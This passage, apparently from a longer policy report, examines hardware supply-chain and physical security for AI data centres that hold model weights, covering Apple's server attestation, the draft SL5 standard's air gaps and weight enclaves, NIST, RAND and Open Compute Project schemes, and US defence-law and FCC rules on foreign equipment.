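1. At the factory, Apple lists the components of each server and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a switch that detects opening.
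2. At the data centre, several Apple teams check the server again and compare data from independent sources. An observer from outside the company monitors the process.
3. If the server passes, Apple issues a certificate for a key tied to its chip. Users' devices refuse to send data to a server without a valid certificate.

This process covers every server, which avoids the sampling problem. Apple also assumes that a few altered machines might get through, so it hides the identity of the user behind each request. This prevents an attacker from directing a chosen person's data to a tampered server.

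Apple (2026) commissioned an outside auditor to examine its controls over the system that prepares these servers for use, covering May 2025 to April 2026. Such an audit is useful evidence of whether Apple follows its own process, but it doesn't establish that the imaging would reveal a Trojan inside a chip.

An AI company that buys servers from others would find the first step hard to copy because it doesn't control the factory. Apple's last safeguard also protects personal data much better than it protects model weights. One tampered server exposes only the personal data in the requests it receives, but it could expose all of a model's weights if it holds a complete copy.

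### Installation, repair and spare parts

Once a server is running, the network that connects the management controllers needs the strictest protection. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating it as "Tier 0", a label for systems whose compromise gives an attacker control of everything else. Operators should isolate it, limit who can reach it and vet whoever supplies its firmware. WilmerHale also recommends disabling vendors' remote access by default. A vendor who needs to connect would get an approved, time-limited session that is logged.

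Thiergart and colleagues set rules for people in the rooms that hold SL5 systems. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Anyone without the highest level of vetting, including a vendor's technician, has an escort throughout, and staff log everything the visitor does. The rules also ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones. An operator can also block USB ports and keep a keyboard and a maintenance laptop permanently in the room, so that technicians don't have to bring their own.

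The labour cost of a second person is modest compared with the cost of the cluster. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have roughly 37 hardware stops a day. If each needed an hour of work on site, a second person would add 37 hours of labour a day, or about five shifts. Finding enough people who can pass the vetting and want the job may be harder.

Urgent repairs can undermine careful purchasing, because staff will be tempted to install whatever part arrives first. An attacker who can cause a failure might use it to get a compromised replacement installed. WilmerHale recommends keeping critical spares for reliability. Spares also help with security, because the operator can buy them with the original order, inspect them without time pressure and lock them away.

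### Disposal

Old drives need erasing or shredding before they leave the building. NIST's guideline SP 800-88 describes how to do this for different kinds of storage. Erasing the drives doesn't remove data from the small memory chips on a server's boards, which can include BMC passwords that other servers may also use.

Manufacturers often want faulty parts back under warranty, but a failed drive may contain part of a checkpoint. The purchase contract should therefore let the operator keep failed drives for destruction and other failed parts for examination.

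### The SL5 draft

In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5, the security level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They wrote it as a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for contributing, but add that this doesn't imply endorsement.

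The outermost layer is an air-gapped network for developing, training and internally using the most capable models. The air gap means these models can't serve the public, but Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they expect the models' value to come increasingly from automated research inside the company.

The network may link several buildings, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so that a backdoor in one doesn't expose the traffic. This is the draft's firmest rule on using several suppliers. For other critical components, it calls for more than one supplier only where feasible.

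Inside the network, "weight enclaves" hold every system that works directly with the weights. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware at its boundary limits how fast data can leave. This limit works even if nobody notices an attack, provided the model is much larger than the answers that must leave the enclave.

Enclave servers that process the protected models also need shielded racks. The specified shielding weakens radio signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, leaving one ten-billionth of their power. That should block the radio leaks from memory and video cables that have been measured in laboratories, although lower-frequency magnetic signals may fall below the range. Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether the racks need to meet the full specification.

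Before accepting accelerators, the buyer tests a sample to check that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. One or two tests can reveal a design flaw, because it affects every chip, but sampling is a poor way to find a single chip that somebody altered during delivery.

### When the weights travel by courier

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a number for the outbound limit. For a one-terabyte model to take a year to leak, the limit has to be about 250,000 bits per second. That is roughly 30,000 characters of text a second, more than enough for staff reading a model's answers. This limit also rules out training one model across several sites in the usual way, because each exchange of gradients the size of the model would take about a year.

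Larger transfers must therefore travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who delivers 100 terabytes in a day moves data at an average of 9.3 billion bits per second, about 37,000 times the network limit. Keeping weights off the network therefore means transporting them by vehicle, and it reintroduces removable drives, which attackers have used in every known framework for crossing air gaps.

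The encryption key should travel separately, so that anyone who steals the drive can't read it. The receiving side is harder to protect, because staff have to connect a drive that has been outside, where somebody could have altered its firmware or added malware. If the drive goes back and forth, malware could also use it to carry instructions and stolen data, as GoldenDealer did.

The draft calls for physical safeguards on these transfers. It requires two people to approve operations on weights, including at least one with the highest vetting. An operator could go further by using each drive for only one trip, sealing and counting the drives, and checking the files on a separate machine before they enter the enclave. The operator would also have to buy the drives as carefully as it buys the servers.

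Thiergart and colleagues call distributed training under this rule a key open question. Their speculative example is training in which sites exchange gradients once a day by courier. They are also unsure whether two encryption devices can protect long-distance links against a state. A company could avoid these problems by training at one site, if that site had enough power and space.

### NIST, RAND and the Open Compute Project

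NIST SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson, names hardware supply-chain attacks as a threat but leaves the supply chain to separate work and gives no rules for vetting suppliers or inspecting deliveries. Its fairly general recommendations for the computing environment include checking every user and device continuously, using hardware roots of trust and confidential computing, and requiring a person to approve critical steps such as deploying a model.

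The SL5 draft is therefore much more specific and is designed to stop much stronger attackers. NIST, however, has more influence on government contracts. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that agencies may eventually write SP 800-239 into contracts, as they did with SP 800-53.

RAND may produce an intermediate standard. Its 2024 study, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, already set a benchmark for SL3. At a July 2026 workshop organised by NIST (2026), Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard". The programme gives no details, and RAND doesn't appear to have published the standard, so its hardware rules can't yet be compared with the SL5 draft.

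The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, focuses on individual devices. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains its two schemes. Under S.A.F.E., launched in 2023, approved outside reviewers examine a device's hardware and firmware and publish a report. S.O.L.I.D., released in January 2026, specifies which protections a device must have, which S.A.F.E. did not. The article promotes a service by Keysight, a company that sells S.A.F.E. reviews.

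Several of the requirements address attacks that researchers have demonstrated. Devices must refuse old firmware versions and let a root of trust measure their firmware. Servers need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra. Each memory module's small configuration chip must be write-protected or cleared at every start, which makes attacks like BadRAM harder. If a device does not meet a requirement, the reviewer may still explain why it is secure.

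Both schemes help buyers with little bargaining power, because many of them can demand the same public specification instead of negotiating separately. The schemes cover the design and firmware that reviewers received, but someone could still alter an approved device on its way to the data centre.

### Which rules are binding

None of these standards binds a private AI company by itself, but a contract can make one binding. The most likely route in the United States is section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The section's central duty is to develop a framework for "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for AI that the Defense Department uses, as quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025).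 The department must weigh the costs of each requirement against its benefits.

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the department must then add the framework to its purchasing rules and its certification programme for contractors. No finished framework appears to have been published yet, so contractors have no new duties under it. Once in place, it should cover companies that develop or host AI for the department. It would probably not cover a cluster that trains only commercial models.

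Section 1512 of the same act requires a security policy for the department's own AI systems, and the policy must cover counterfeit parts, among other risks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA* lists other sections that prohibit buying from, or dealing with, certain entities in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

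Restrictions on foreign equipment apply more widely but do not yet cover most data-centre parts. *Konec „Made in China“ v amerických sítích?*, on the Czech site mobilenet.cz, cites a Reuters report that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) banned imports of new Chinese drones in December 2025 and new Chinese consumer routers in March 2026. In April the FCC proposed banning all equipment imports from makers on its security list, including Huawei and ZTE. It has also advanced proposals to stop Chinese laboratories testing electronics for the US market and to bar three Chinese telecom companies from operating US data centres.

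Hindustan Times reported that the FCC hoped to publish its planned measure on optical transceivers this year. The measure would cover new models, so operators could presumably keep the ones they have installed. Executive Order 14421 can restrict foreign equipment for the bulk power system that supplies data centres, though WilmerHale notes that the order's reach depends on Department of Energy decisions.

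| Rule or standard | Status in October 2026 | Binding on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 standard | Draft 0.1 | No |
| NIST SP 800-239 | Draft; comments closed on 25 September | No, unless a contract requires it |
| RAND SL3 standard | Presented in July | No |
| S.A.F.E. and S.O.L.I.D. | In use | Only if a buyer requires them |
| Section 1513 | Law; framework not yet public | Not yet; later for defence contractors |
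| FCC ban on new Chinese transceivers | In preparation in August | Not yet |

### What AI developers say they protect against

Developers' public commitments have been clearer about stolen weights than about tampered hardware. Anthropic's 2025 security standard for its more capable models, called ASL-3, covered criminal groups, corporate spies, most insiders and untargeted state hacking. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. These are the attackers most likely to intercept a server or plant a chip.

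Anthropic rewrote the wider policy in February 2026, so the 2025 list may not describe its current commitments. When the company introduced the ASL-3 measures in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its model weights. The SL5 draft's outbound limit builds on one a leading developer has already tried, although Anthropic's version did not involve an air gap.

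The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched its recommendations to RAND's security levels. The highest it recommended was SL4, for models that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 for a company approaching that capability.

### Cost, speed and who pays

The dispute over the burden of these measures mostly concerns the air gap and the enclaves. Better contracts, inspected spares and isolated management networks cost money but barely affect researchers. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside an enclave, so a researcher who wants to examine the weights has to wait until someone has tested and signed the program that will do it. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the delay by letting untested experiments run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

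A company that accepts these delays alone may lose ground to its competitors. IAPS argues that private firms will probably spend too little on security because some of the harm from a theft falls on national security and other companies. Nevo agrees in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone won't solve the problem. The task force behind the draft wants companies to be ready to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

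### Replacing Chinese components

IAPS recommends that governments map the components that AI data centres buy from China and move production to more trusted places. It cites the risk of tampering and the risk that Beijing could cut off supplies. The second is a strong reason to do this even if nobody tampers with a part.

Replacement could also leave buyers, who already have little bargaining power, with fewer suppliers and higher prices. It doesn't guarantee untampered equipment either, since the NSA altered products made by American companies. Encrypting the links between accelerators would stop a malicious transceiver from reading the weights, wherever it came from, though the transceiver could still cut the connection. Replacement is therefore most justified for parts that have updatable firmware and could stop the cluster.

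IAPS proposed a rule from the Commerce Department, but Commerce has shelved its draft restrictions, and US policy on this is now moving through the FCC. Jeydel's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* argues that the FCC's recent rules raise serious questions about the future of Commerce's technology supply-chain office. The FCC bans categories of equipment quickly, while IAPS wanted a full map of the dependencies first.

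### Whether companies can reach SL5 alone

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough. Their vetting system copies the US government's security clearance form, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. They suggest companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or a new law. The Trusted Foundry programme for making chips and the strongest class of network encryption devices are also normally available only to the government and its contractors. The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that gives.

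The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that companies will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. The institute hosts the task force, so it has an interest in presenting the work as urgent, but in 2024 RAND also judged SL5 out of reach.

Government help has limits too. IAPS notes that foreign attackers frequently break into high-security government systems, and Agent.BTZ reached the Pentagon's top-secret network despite cleared staff and an air gap. Governments could help more modestly by sharing information about attacks. OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder had no link to a foreign government. IAPS wants companies to report such incidents and governments to share what they know in return. One buyer could then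 learn about a tampered delivery that another had already found.
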